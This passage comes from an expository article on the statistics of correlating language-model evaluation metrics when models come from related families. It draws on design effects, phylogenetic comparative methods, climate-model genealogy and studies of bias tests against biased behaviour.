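| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 12.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.56 | 5.6 | 0.84 |

An evaluator who ignores the families in the last row will use 0.44 as the threshold. By Student's formula with 5.6 models, the correlation between two unrelated metrics would be above 0.44 or below −0.44 about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the nominal 5 per cent.

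Adding more models from the same four families barely helps. With ten models in each, 40 in total, the effective number rises only from 5.6 to 5.9, and it can never exceed 4/0.64, or 6.25. With 40 models in eight families of five, it would be 11.2.

Including many models from one family can make a sample worse than including only one of them. Suppose an evaluator has 18 unrelated models and eight sizes of another model, again with ρ at 0.8 for both metrics. The 26 models count as only about 11 independent ones, because the eight relatives pull the correlation towards whatever is peculiar to their family. Keeping one of the eight would leave 19 independent models.

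Evaluators rarely know ρ. They can estimate it by comparing the variation between families with the variation inside them, but an estimate from four families is very rough. Wang and colleagues found differences between developers, which suggests that ρ is not near zero for safety metrics. A cautious evaluator can average the scores in each family and correlate the averages, but with four families the correlation would need to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

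### When relatedness raises the correlation itself

Relatedness makes a correlation less certain, but it doesn't by itself push the correlation up. If the traits that families inherit on metric x are unrelated to those they inherit on metric y, the correlation is as likely to be negative as positive. Among 100 pairs of unrelated metrics tested on the 20 models above, about 20 would have a correlation above 0.44 and about 20 would have one below −0.44. An evaluator whose models come from a few large families should therefore expect many strong correlations in both directions, even between unrelated metrics.

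Agreement between two metrics will be systematically too high only if something moves both in the same direction. General capability can do this across all models, and a developer's training can do it for one family. For example, a company worried about its reputation may train its models to resist jailbreaks and avoid stereotypes, while another does neither. Jailbreak safety and bias scores would then correlate across the two companies' models, even if training a model to resist jailbreaks had no effect on its bias, or the reverse.

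With the proportions of variance that lie between families in place of those between models, the earlier formula for the pooled correlation shows the size of this effect:

r = √(ρ_xρ_y) r_families + √((1 − ρ_x)(1 − ρ_y)) r_inside

Here r_families is the correlation between the family averages and r_inside is the correlation among models in the same family. Suppose both ρ are 0.8, the family averages correlate at 0.75 because careful developers are careful about everything, and scores within families are uncorrelated. The overall correlation is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Adding more developers who follow the same pattern makes the estimate more precise but leaves it at 0.6. A cluster bootstrap corrects the width of the confidence interval but doesn't change its centre.

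The correlation of 0.6 is real, and a company could use it to rank existing models, but it doesn't show that the two metrics measure the same construct.

A judge model can have a similar effect if it gives higher marks to related models. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

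Kim and colleagues found that when a judge and a model share a mistaken belief, the judge marks the model's wrong answer as right. On HELM, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using one judge for two alignment metrics therefore risks inflating the scores of related models on both. The evidence comes from questions with right answers, so the size of the effect on judgements of honesty or harm is uncertain.

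Even the choice of test items can favour some families over others. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a grammar test, kept items that models from a panel of five developers had got wrong. To check for bias against these developers, it rescored each family on only the items that would have qualified without that family's panel member. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, Meta's models gained 0.12, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. The gain remained when the panel member itself was left out, so choosing items that one model fails also lowers its relatives' scores. If two benchmarks use the same model to select difficult items, its whole family will score lower on both, and the benchmarks will appear to agree.

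An evaluator can look for such causes by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores, which removes everything the family has in common, and correlating what remains. In the example of 20 models in four families, the remaining correlation is significant if it exceeds about 0.48. But if ρ is 0.8, the subtraction leaves only a fifth of the variance in each metric, and measurement noise makes up a larger share of that remainder than of the original variance. A low correlation within families could therefore mean that a developer's recipe caused the overall correlation, or just that each model answered too few questions.

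## Species and climate models: correlations across related cases

The design effect treats all members of a model family as equally related, but ancestry has levels. Two chat models tuned from the same base model are more closely related to each other than to the next version of that base, and all three are more closely related to each other than to another company's models. Biologists have a method for correcting correlations for this kind of ancestry. Climate scientists also work with models that descend from one another, and they have tested whether correlations found in one generation of models hold in the next.

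### Forty species that count as three

To find out whether two traits, such as body size and brain size, evolve together, biologists often plot one point per species and fit a line. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed that the usual tests fail on such plots because species inherit their traits from common ancestors. In its worst case, 40 simulated species descend from two ancestors, 20 from each, and the two traits drift randomly and independently of each other. The traits are unrelated within each group, but the two ancestors happened to differ in both, so the 40 points form two clusters and a fitted line has a statistically significant slope. Felsenstein estimated that the plot contains closer to 3 independent points than 40.

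Rank correlation doesn't solve the problem. On the same data, a Spearman correlation was close to significant, with a p-value just under 0.065. Random sampling doesn't help either. Suppose two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, and a biologist draws 50 of the 200 at random. The sample still effectively contains only two species. An evaluator faces a similar problem when picking models at random from a public repository, where a few base models have many fine-tuned descendants.

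Felsenstein allows species to count as independent in one case, when a trait responds almost instantly to the current environment and so doesn't depend on ancestry. The equivalent for AI would be a final round of training that completely determined a model's refusals, whatever base model it started from. Even then, models from the same developer would resemble each other if they had the same final round, so a correlation between two metrics might only reflect that shared training.

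### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein replaces the scores with differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between two other sisters. He assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, in many small random steps that are equally likely to go up or down. The total change along a branch then averages zero and has a variance proportional to the branch's length, v. The procedure has four steps.

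1. Find two neighbouring tips of the tree, i and j, that have a common ancestor k.
2. Subtract one score from the other. This difference is a contrast, and its variance is proportional to v_i + v_j.
3. Remove both tips and give k the weighted average of their scores, with weights 1/v_i and 1/v_j, so that the tip on the shorter branch counts for more.
4. Lengthen the branch below k by v_i v_j/(v_i + v_j). The average only estimates the ancestor's score, and the error in it is indistinguishable from extra evolution.

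The biologist repeats these steps until one tip is left, which yields n − 1 contrasts from n species, and divides each contrast by the square root of its variance. With c_x and c_y for the scaled contrasts in the two traits, the correlation is

r = Σ c_x c_y / √( Σ c_x² · Σ c_y² )

Unlike the Pearson formula, this one doesn't subtract an average, because every contrast has an expected value of zero.

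Suppose four language models are scored on two metrics. Models A1 and A2, from one family, score (2, 5) and (3, 4). Models B1 and B2, from another, score (8, 10) and (9, 9). The ordinary correlation between the metrics is 0.935. Let each branch from a family's ancestor to a model have length 1, and each branch from the root of the tree to a family's ancestor have length w.

| Contrast | Metric x | Metric y | Variance |
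|---|---|---|---|
| A1 − A2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| B1 − B2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Family B − family A | 6 | 5 | 2w + 1 |

The last row comes from the family averages, (2.5, 4.5) and (8.5, 9.5). Its variance is 2w for the two long branches plus one half for the error in each family average. Within each family, the model with the higher x has the lower y, but the family with the higher average x also has the higher average y. How much each contrast counts depends on w.

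Under Brownian motion, the scores of two members of one family correlate at w/(w + 1) across the whole population of models. This correlation is the ρ in the design effect, so an evaluator who chooses w also chooses ρ.

| w | ρ | Correlation from contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.935 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 8.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 14.5 | 0.94 | 0 |
| No limit | 1 | −1 |

At w = 0 there are no families, and the contrasts reproduce the ordinary correlation exactly. As w grows, the difference between the families gets less weight, because a large difference can arise by chance along a long branch. In the limit, the result is the same as subtracting each family's average and correlating what remains. The branch lengths therefore determine where independent contrasts fall between ignoring families and removing their averages entirely. With only four models, none of the positive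 values in the table is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The corrected figure estimates whether x and y tend to change together along a lineage, so a company that only wants to rank these four models doesn't need it.

### Phylogenetic regression

Biologists now often use a more general method, phylogenetic regression, which keeps the original scores and changes the assumption about errors. It fits the line

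y_i = a + b x_i + e_i

where the errors e_i and e_j of two species may be correlated. Their covariance is proportional to the length of the path that the two species share from the root of the tree. In the example, it is w for two models of the same family and 0 for models of different families, and each model's own variance is w + 1. If V is the table of all these values and X has a column of ones and a column of x scores, the estimates are

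(a, b) = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ XᵀV⁻¹y

Ordinary regression is the special case in which V has zeros off the diagonal. For the four models it gives a slope of 0.78. With w = 1 the slope is 0.69, and with w = 8.5 it is 0.22. Fitting a line through the origin to the independent contrasts gives the same slopes, so the two methods are equivalent under Brownian motion.

The regression form is more flexible. An evaluator can control for capability and ancestry together by adding general capability as another predictor. They can also multiply the off-diagonal values of V by a number between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, which lets ancestry matter less than the tree implies. V can be any valid covariance matrix, including one that doesn't come from a tree.

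Both methods need the shape of the tree, the branch lengths and a model of how traits change. Branch lengths are measured in expected variance of change rather than years, so a lineage that changes quickly has long branches. Brownian motion also rules out some likely patterns, such as correlated changes in lineages under the same pressure. Felsenstein gives shared weather and shared predators as examples. A wave of public criticism that leads several companies to train against sycophancy in the same year would have the same effect. Díaz-Uriarte and Garland (1996), in *Testing Hypotheses of Correlated Evolution Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts*, measured how departures from Brownian motion affect the error rate. They simulated traits under 15 models of evolution on two trees, one of 15 salamander species and one of 49 carnivores and ungulates. An evaluator could do the same with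 a plausible tree of language models and count how often two unrelated metrics appear to correlate.

Felsenstein warns that estimating the branch lengths from the scores themselves is partly circular, and that preliminary work suggested one can infer either the tree or the correlation from two traits, but not both. In the example, one could choose the w that makes the scaled difference between the families as large as the typical scaled difference inside them. The x scores give w = 35.5 and the y scores give w = 24.5, and the resulting correlations are −0.41 and −0.25. Each estimate rests on a single difference between two families.

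Close relatives have similar scores, so the contrast between them may be mostly measurement noise, yet the method weights it heavily because its branches are short. Adding the noise variance to the length of each model's own branch corrects for this. If the noise has twice the variance of the real change, those branches grow from 1 to 3, and the correlation at w = 8.5 rises from 0.25 to 0.63.

Some of Felsenstein's reviewers found his message "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simple method that didn't require a detailed tree. The best he could offer was to use only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, chosen so that no animal descends from the latest common ancestor of another pair. The differences within pairs are then independent even if the branch lengths are unknown, and a sign test can check whether the animal with more of one trait usually has more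 of the other. This method discards at least half of the data. For language models, each pair could be two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with a different base for each pair. If all the pairs showed the same direction of association, six pairs would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, but five would not.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate models are computer simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Research centres run the same experiments on their models for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose successive rounds include CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Like language models, climate models are expensive to build, and centres reuse what they have. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, clustered models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall they simulate. Models were strongly similar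 if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. A sequel, *Climate model genealogy* (2013), found that most CMIP5 models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some also exchanged code and ideas with other models. It argued that this interdependence makes collections of models harder to interpret and mostly goes unnoticed.

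Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, put a number on it for 24 CMIP3 models. For 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness and surface temperature, they mapped each model's error, the difference between simulated and observed climate. They then removed the pattern of error that the models had in common and asked how many independent maps the remaining errors amounted to. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations between models:

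M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This equals M²/Σr², where M is the number of models and the sum covers every squared correlation in the table, including each model's correlation of 1 with itself. If every pair correlates at ρ, it becomes M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ²). The divisor is the same as the design effect for a correlation between two metrics.

The 24 models counted as about 7.5 independent models by this method and about 9 by the other. By the formula, a correlation of about 0.31 between every pair, positive or negative, is enough to reduce 24 to 7.5. When Pennell and Reichler kept in the error common to all the models, the eigenvalue method gave only three or four. The lower figure is the relevant one for averaging the models' forecasts, because averaging can't remove an error they all share. For a correlation across models, where shared errors drop out, the higher figure is the better guide.

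The effective number ranged from about 3 to about 15, depending on the quantity. It was low for smooth, large-scale quantities, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and high for patchy ones, such as rainfall. A set of language models is therefore unlikely to have one effective size that applies to sycophancy, refusal and bias alike.

Pennell and Reichler dropped six climate models that had a close relative from the same centre or with shared code, but the effective number of models rose by less than 10 per cent. Even after they subtracted the common error, most of the similarity was spread across the whole collection. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable pattern when small language models estimate rough quantities, with models from the same family not distinguishably more correlated than others. Keeping one model per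 family therefore removes one source of dependence, but perhaps not the largest.

### How emergent constraints fared in the next generation

Climate scientists use correlations across models to narrow their forecasts. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It ranges from 2.1 to 4.7 degrees in CMIP5 models, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers therefore look for an observable feature of today's climate that correlates with sensitivity across the models, a relationship they call an emergent constraint. They fit a line, measure the feature in the real climate, and read an estimate of the real sensitivity off the line. For example, models with high sensitivity tend to have more cloud over the southern mid-latitudes and less over the tropics, so satellite measurements of cloud cover can help estimate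 the real sensitivity.

An evaluator does something similar with an easily measured metric that correlates across models with one that is harder to measure. A new generation of models is a good test of such a correlation because the people who found it could not have seen those models. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, ran this test on 11 published constraints, all of which predate the CMIP6 data. The table gives R², the squared correlation, for six of them.

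| Observable quantity | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Response of cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics against southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Error in rainfall over the southeastern Pacific | 0.33 | Below 0.01 |
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Response of low marine cloud to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 |

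Eight of the 11 constraints were significant at the 5 per cent level in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. The ranges they implied for climate sensitivity were on average 51 per cent wider in CMIP6. One constraint, based on humidity, was weak in both generations and changed sign. Schlund and colleagues also cite an earlier study that tested five older constraints on CMIP5 models and found that only one constraint passed.

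They point out that five out of 11 is still better than chance, but they calculated their p-values as if the models were independent, which they acknowledge is not true. Each CMIP6 test used up to about 40 models. If these were equivalent to 20 independent models, R² would have to exceed 0.20 for significance, and only the last constraint in the table would pass. Pennell and Reichler's figures for the CMIP3 models imply that the effective number of independent models was well under half the actual number.

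That last constraint was found using mostly CMIP5 models, and on those 15 models its R² was 0.38. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, R² dropped to 0.05. In CMIP6, it was higher than for any other constraint in either generation. If they had tested the constraint only on the fuller CMIP5 set, they would have had good reason to discard it. The result depended on the choice of models, as it did for R-Judge and AgentHarm when the sample grew from seven models to 18.

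Chance probably explains some of the decline, as it did for the early correlations between agent benchmarks. Schlund and colleagues think changes in the models probably matter more. CMIP5 models differed in sensitivity mainly because they handled low subtropical clouds differently, and most of the constraints tracked those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean accounted for part of the high sensitivity of some models, and the old constraints mostly did not track them. All 11 constraints had a proposed physical explanation, so having a plausible mechanism did not prevent a constraint from failing. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating each constraint as evidence about the process it tracks, not about sensitivity as a whole.

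Something similar could easily happen with alignment metrics. Suppose one year's models differ in sycophancy mainly because they differ in size, and a quick test that also depends on size predicts sycophancy well. If the next year's models differ mainly because of how developers train them to respond to users, the quick test will stop working, although neither metric has changed. The closest equivalent in AI so far is Desai and colleagues' split of their 53 models by release date, where most of the main results held. But they chose their statistics after they had data on all the models, whereas the climate constraints had to predict data that did not yet exist.

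### Trees of language models

To use Felsenstein's method on language models, an evaluator needs a tree showing how the models are related. Public records cover part of this tree, and researchers have tried to reconstruct the rest from the models' behaviour. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows from population genetics, treating the words a model generates after a given text like the variants of a gene. It recovers known families and sub-families of models and uses the relationships to predict benchmark scores.

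Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a larger attempt in *LLM DNA*. They collected the answers of 305 open models from 153 organisations to 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They joined the 600 lists for each language model and compressed the result, so that the distance between two models reflects how differently they answer. They then built a tree from the distances with neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from biology. The tree roughly follows the order in which the models appeared, and places Llama 3 after Llama 2, even though the method does not use release dates.

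Wu and colleagues tested their method on 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs. A classifier using the method's distances separated the two groups with an AUC of up to 0.992, while the rule that models from the same organisation are related was right only 59 per cent of the time. The test sets were small, about 33 pairs each. The random pairs probably came mostly from different families, so the result shows that the method can identify close relatives. It gives little evidence about whether the deeper branches, which w represents in the worked example, are in the right place.

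The branch lengths are a bigger difficulty. In the tree, length means distance between answers to general benchmark questions, whereas Felsenstein's method needs the expected variance of change in the metric under study. The two can differ. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10 mathematics examples, its distance from the original was 0.69, and with 10,000 examples it was 0.80. Fine-tuning a model to refuse more requests might barely alter its benchmark answers but greatly change its safety scores. The method for building the tree needs only a model's text, so it could in principle run on closed models, but outsiders can't check those distances against a record of what the developer did.

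A tree built from benchmark answers also has the circularity that Felsenstein warned about. Accurate models give similar answers, so they may look more closely related than they are. If an evaluator used the tree to correct a correlation between metrics that depend on capability, the correction would remove part of the effect under study. Prompts with no right answer may reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with strings of random words and got an AUC of 0.987, about as good as with the benchmarks.

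Language models can inherit from several sources, so their history isn't a tree. A distilled model descends from its base model and also learns from its teacher. Developers also merge two or more models by averaging their weights, and nearly all developers train on overlapping text from the web. Neighbour joining produces a tree whatever the true history. In a map of the 305 models, versions of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek's outputs lie near the other Qwen models, and a tree that puts them there can't show what they learned from DeepSeek.

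Phylogenetic regression can handle several parents in principle. If a merged model's score were the average of its two parents' scores plus some new change, its covariance with any other model would be the average of the parents' covariances with that model, and these values could go directly into V. But averaging the weights of two models doesn't necessarily average their behaviour, so this rule would need testing.

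No published study appears to have applied independent contrasts or phylogenetic regression to the correlation between two language-model scores. The nearest equivalents are the cluster bootstraps over families and developers. In the four-model worked example, half of the family-bootstrap draws contain the same family twice and give a correlation of −1, and the other half give 0.935.

For now, an evaluator can recompute the correlation for several plausible values of ρ and report whether the conclusion still holds. If it holds at ρ = 0.5 but not at 0.8, readers should know that it depends on an assumption about ancestry. Biologists usually have to estimate the traits of ancestral species because those species are extinct, but the parent of a fine-tuned open model is often still available to download. Evaluators can then score parent and descendant on both metrics and measure the change between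 them directly.

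## Bias tests and biased behaviour across model variants

Before chat models were common, researchers studying gender bias compared a parent model with altered versions of it. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Later studies used models that had been trained separately. Both sets of studies examined whether an easy-to-run bias test predicts biased behaviour, and usually found that it does not.

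### Embeddings with more and less bias

The usual cheap test for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It can measure, for example, whether career words are closer to male words than family words are. For a single word w, let

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over the male words and b over the female words. The cosine, cos, is near 1 if two words have similar lists of numbers and near 0 if the lists are unrelated. The score is then

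WEAT = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation of s over all the career and family words. If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.05 and SD is 0.10, the score is 1.5.

WEAT was designed to show that embeddings reproduce associations that psychologists had found in people. Other researchers then used it to judge whether a method had removed bias from an embedding, assuming that applications built on the embedding would become less biased too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research that had tested this assumption, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

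Each experiment began by measuring the WEAT score of an ordinary embedding and the bias of an application built on it. The embedding was then made less biased or, by running the same method in reverse, more biased, and both measurements were repeated. One method removes some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, or some that go against one, up to 5 per cent of the training text. The other, Attract-Repel, moves pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together in a finished embedding.

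The study built two kinds of application. A coreference system works out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased one makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. A hate speech detector is biased if it is more accurate on abuse aimed at one group than at another. Combining two embedding algorithms (word2vec and fastText), two languages, several word lists and two measures of the accuracy gap produced 32 scatter plots.

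If WEAT were a dependable proxy for biased behaviour, the two would correlate positively in every experiment. In English coreference, the correlations were moderately positive for word2vec and absent for fastText. In Spanish hate speech detection, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow combination of conditions, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute it to noise. In English hate speech detection, WEAT and the gap in recall looked unrelated until the researchers split the data by the method used to alter the embeddings. The correlation was moderately positive for embeddings altered after training and moderately negative for those altered through their training text, so the two had cancelled out in the combined data.

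A developer who lowered the WEAT score by editing the training text would therefore have tended to worsen this detector's recall gap. The effect on the gap depends on how the score is lowered.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to show the clearest relation because both the test and the task use common career words. They suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because it builds each word from fragments. Changing "child" also changes "childish" and every other word that shares a fragment with it.

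Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argue that the test and the task did not match. One of the WEAT word lists concerns school subjects (boys do mathematics, girls do arts), while the coreference task concerns professions, so a missing correlation might only mean that the two metrics measured different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao repeated the design but took the test words from the dataset behind each application. Correlations were then moderate to high for some applications and close to zero for others. The mismatch thus explains part of the earlier result, but a developer still can't tell in advance whether the test will work for a new application.

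### Nineteen pretrained language models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of metric across 19 existing language models, without altering any of them to change its bias. The models were four sizes of ALBERT, two of BERT, three versions of RoBERTa, five of GPT-2, three of GPT-Neo and two of XLNet, counting distilled (smaller) versions with the models they were derived from.

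Two of the quick tests, CEAT and ILPS, measure how closely a model associates groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant words. One set of behavioural tests counts false alarms on text that mentions each group, after the models have been fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and hate speech. Another behavioural test, BOLD, has models finish sentences from Wikipedia and scores the sentiment and toxicity of the results. A model's bias on each metric is the variance of its scores across groups, so a model that treats all groups alike scores zero.

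The main table holds 24 Pearson correlations between the bias tests and biased behaviour, covering gender, race and religion. They range from −0.58 to 0.73, and their average is 0.01.

The BOLD results cover 12 models rather than 19 because Cao and colleagues left out ALBERT, XLNet and DistilRoBERTa, which are not suited to generating text. If the tests and behaviours were unrelated and the models independent, the squared correlations would average 1/11, or 0.09, for BOLD and 1/18, or 0.06, for the two detection tasks. The actual averages are nearly twice as large, at 0.17 and 0.10. A mix of real positive and negative correlations could cause this, but so could related models, since the design effect widens the spread of correlations in both directions. The 24 figures overlap heavily, so this is only a rough indication.

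Cao and colleagues suspected a mismatch between CEAT, which uses pleasant and unpleasant words, and the behavioural metrics, most of which concern toxicity. They replaced those words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones. The table gives the correlations before and after the change.

| Behaviour | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
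| False alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text (BOLD) | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, and the average went from 0.11 to 0.39. Shared vocabulary probably isn't the reason, because the new words came from the toxicity detection dataset and that row improved least. The 0.91 correlation is somewhat suspect. Eight of the 12 models behind it are GPT-type models that write from left to right, while the other four fill in blanks and need a different procedure to generate text. If the two groups differ on both metrics, that alone could produce a high correlation.

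Other adjustments made little difference. For stereotypes about race, restricting the comparison to groups that both metrics cover raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08. With 12 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.3, so little can be concluded from either change.

The behavioural scores were sensitive too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature, a setting that makes its text more varied, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. This comparison used only five prompts, but it shows that a model's measured behaviour depends on settings that play no part in the bias tests. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), which examined five BERT-type models, found many of the bias tests incompatible with one another and recommended also measuring bias in the application.

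### Altered copies and separately trained models

An embedding and its altered copies share an algorithm, a size and nearly all their training text, so differences in these can't produce a correlation between two scores, as they can across separately trained models. Altered copies are therefore the right sample for a developer who wants to know whether a debiasing method works. Debiasing could have a real effect even if the two scores were uncorrelated across the 19 pretrained models.

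The hundreds of models in the embedding study are altered copies made with only two methods of alteration and two algorithms, and in one task the sign of the correlation depended on the method. Predicting the effect of a third method would require testing more methods, since more copies made with the same two would add very little. The alterations also used word lists expanded from WEAT's own lists, so they directly targeted what the test measures. A developer who debiases a model with other words might find a different correlation.

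Separately trained models can show whether a test correctly ranks models that differ in the ways real models do. Altered copies can't, because an artificial change in bias may be larger than any natural difference, or different in kind. Katô and Miyao criticise the study of 19 models because none had been debiased, so the sample lacked graded levels of bias. The objection is sound for studying the effects of debiasing but matters less for choosing among the 19 models. Even then, if the models barely differ in bias, noise will dominate and any correlation will be low.

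### Three questionnaires and 17 chat models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave chat models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory has 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended", which respondents rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale has eight questions about Black people in American society. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

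They paired each questionnaire with a task that resembles ordinary use.

- For sexism, the model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and a word count measured how stereotypically the letters described them.
- For racism, the model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in being white or Black. The score is the difference in the average prosperity of the neighbourhoods, using an index that adds up seven census indicators such as income and unemployment.
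- For morality, the model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral value at stake.

They ran everything five times with different random seeds and correlated the models' average scores by rank.

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other as psychological theory predicts. Sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. An earlier version of the paper, which gives the number of models as 13, reported correlations of 0.53, 0.43 and −0.28.

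The models' questionnaire scores did not match their behaviour. The paper describes the correlations between the two as weakly to strongly negative for sexism and racism, so models that rejected sexist and racist statements tended to write more stereotyped letters and give more unequal housing advice. For the five moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Earlier research on people, by contrast, had linked high scores on the sexism inventory to harsher judgements of female job applicants.

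Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in ratings of schoolchildren, where different traits measured the same way agreed better than one trait measured in two ways. Across the 16 models with published scores for both behaviours, sexism in the letters and racism in the housing advice have a rank correlation of only 0.10. Whatever makes the two questionnaires correlate at 0.47 does not seem to link the two behaviours.

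### What agreement among the questionnaires can mean

The 17 models fall into four families: four Llama models, including a fine-tuned one called Centaur; six Google models (four Gemma and two Gemini); two Mistral models; and five Qwen models. The behavioural comparison excludes Centaur because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

Even with 17 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and none of the three does. A one-sided test is defensible because the theory predicted the signs, and the first two correlations pass its lower threshold of about 0.41. But if the questionnaire scores of related models correlate at 0.5, the design effect reduces the effective number of models from 17 to about nine, and the one-sided threshold rises to nearly 0.6. All three signs match the theory, which is some evidence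 for it, but this would happen one time in eight if the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Scores on the two questionnaires could also correlate because some models tend to agree with whatever they read. Six of the 22 sexism statements are reverse-scored, so a model that always strongly agreed would score 3.6 on the inventory, and one that always strongly disagreed would score 1.4. The morality questionnaire has no reversed items, so the same two models would score at opposite ends of its scale. A tendency to agree would therefore raise the correlation between authority and benevolent sexism. But it would also push the correlation between fairness and hostile sexism towards positive values, and that correlation was negative, so this tendency can't explain all three results.

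A habit of giving socially acceptable answers could produce all three correlations. A model trained to sound unobjectionable will reject sexist and racist statements, endorse fairness and perhaps be lukewarm about authority. If some developers train this habit more thoroughly than others, the correlations will have the signs that theory predicts. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that blunt statements about women trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

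Some of the answers don't express any view. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism inventory, about what it would keep by picking one of the six options at random. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers when the options were reversed and all of them when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, which is what would happen if it always chose the same position in the list. For such models the questionnaire is invalid whatever the behavioural data show. Most of the larger models were much more consistent, so their scores need a different explanation.

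### What the behavioural scores measure

The fault could also lie in the behavioural scores, but noise between runs is a weak explanation. Based on a comparison of the published variation between seeds with the differences between models, noise accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in the five-run averages for housing, 17 per cent for the letters and between 12 and 26 per cent for the five moral values. That much noise would shrink a correlation by at most 14 per cent and would not tend to make a positive correlation negative.

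A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, as the word count for the letters shows. All the women in the letters are called Kelly and all the men Joseph. The word count uses five lists, and an odds ratio for each list compares how often its words appear in letters for men and for women. The "communal" list is meant to capture warm and family-oriented descriptions of women, but it includes "him" and "her". Letters about Kelly very often contain "her", as in "her work", while letters about Joseph contain "his", which is not on the list.

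Suppose "her" makes up 5 per cent of the words in Kelly's letters, "him" makes up 0.4 per cent in Joseph's, and other communal words make up 1.5 per cent of both. The odds ratio for this list is then

(0.065/0.935) / (0.019/0.981) = 3.6

If the other four lists show no difference, each has a ratio of 1 and the average is 1.52. The 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. Unless the analysis handled pronouns in a way the paper doesn't describe, a model without stereotypes could score in this range, and much of the variation may reflect how often a model repeats a pronoun. A weak or negative correlation with the sexism questionnaire would then provide little evidence about the questionnaire.

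### Model size as a common cause

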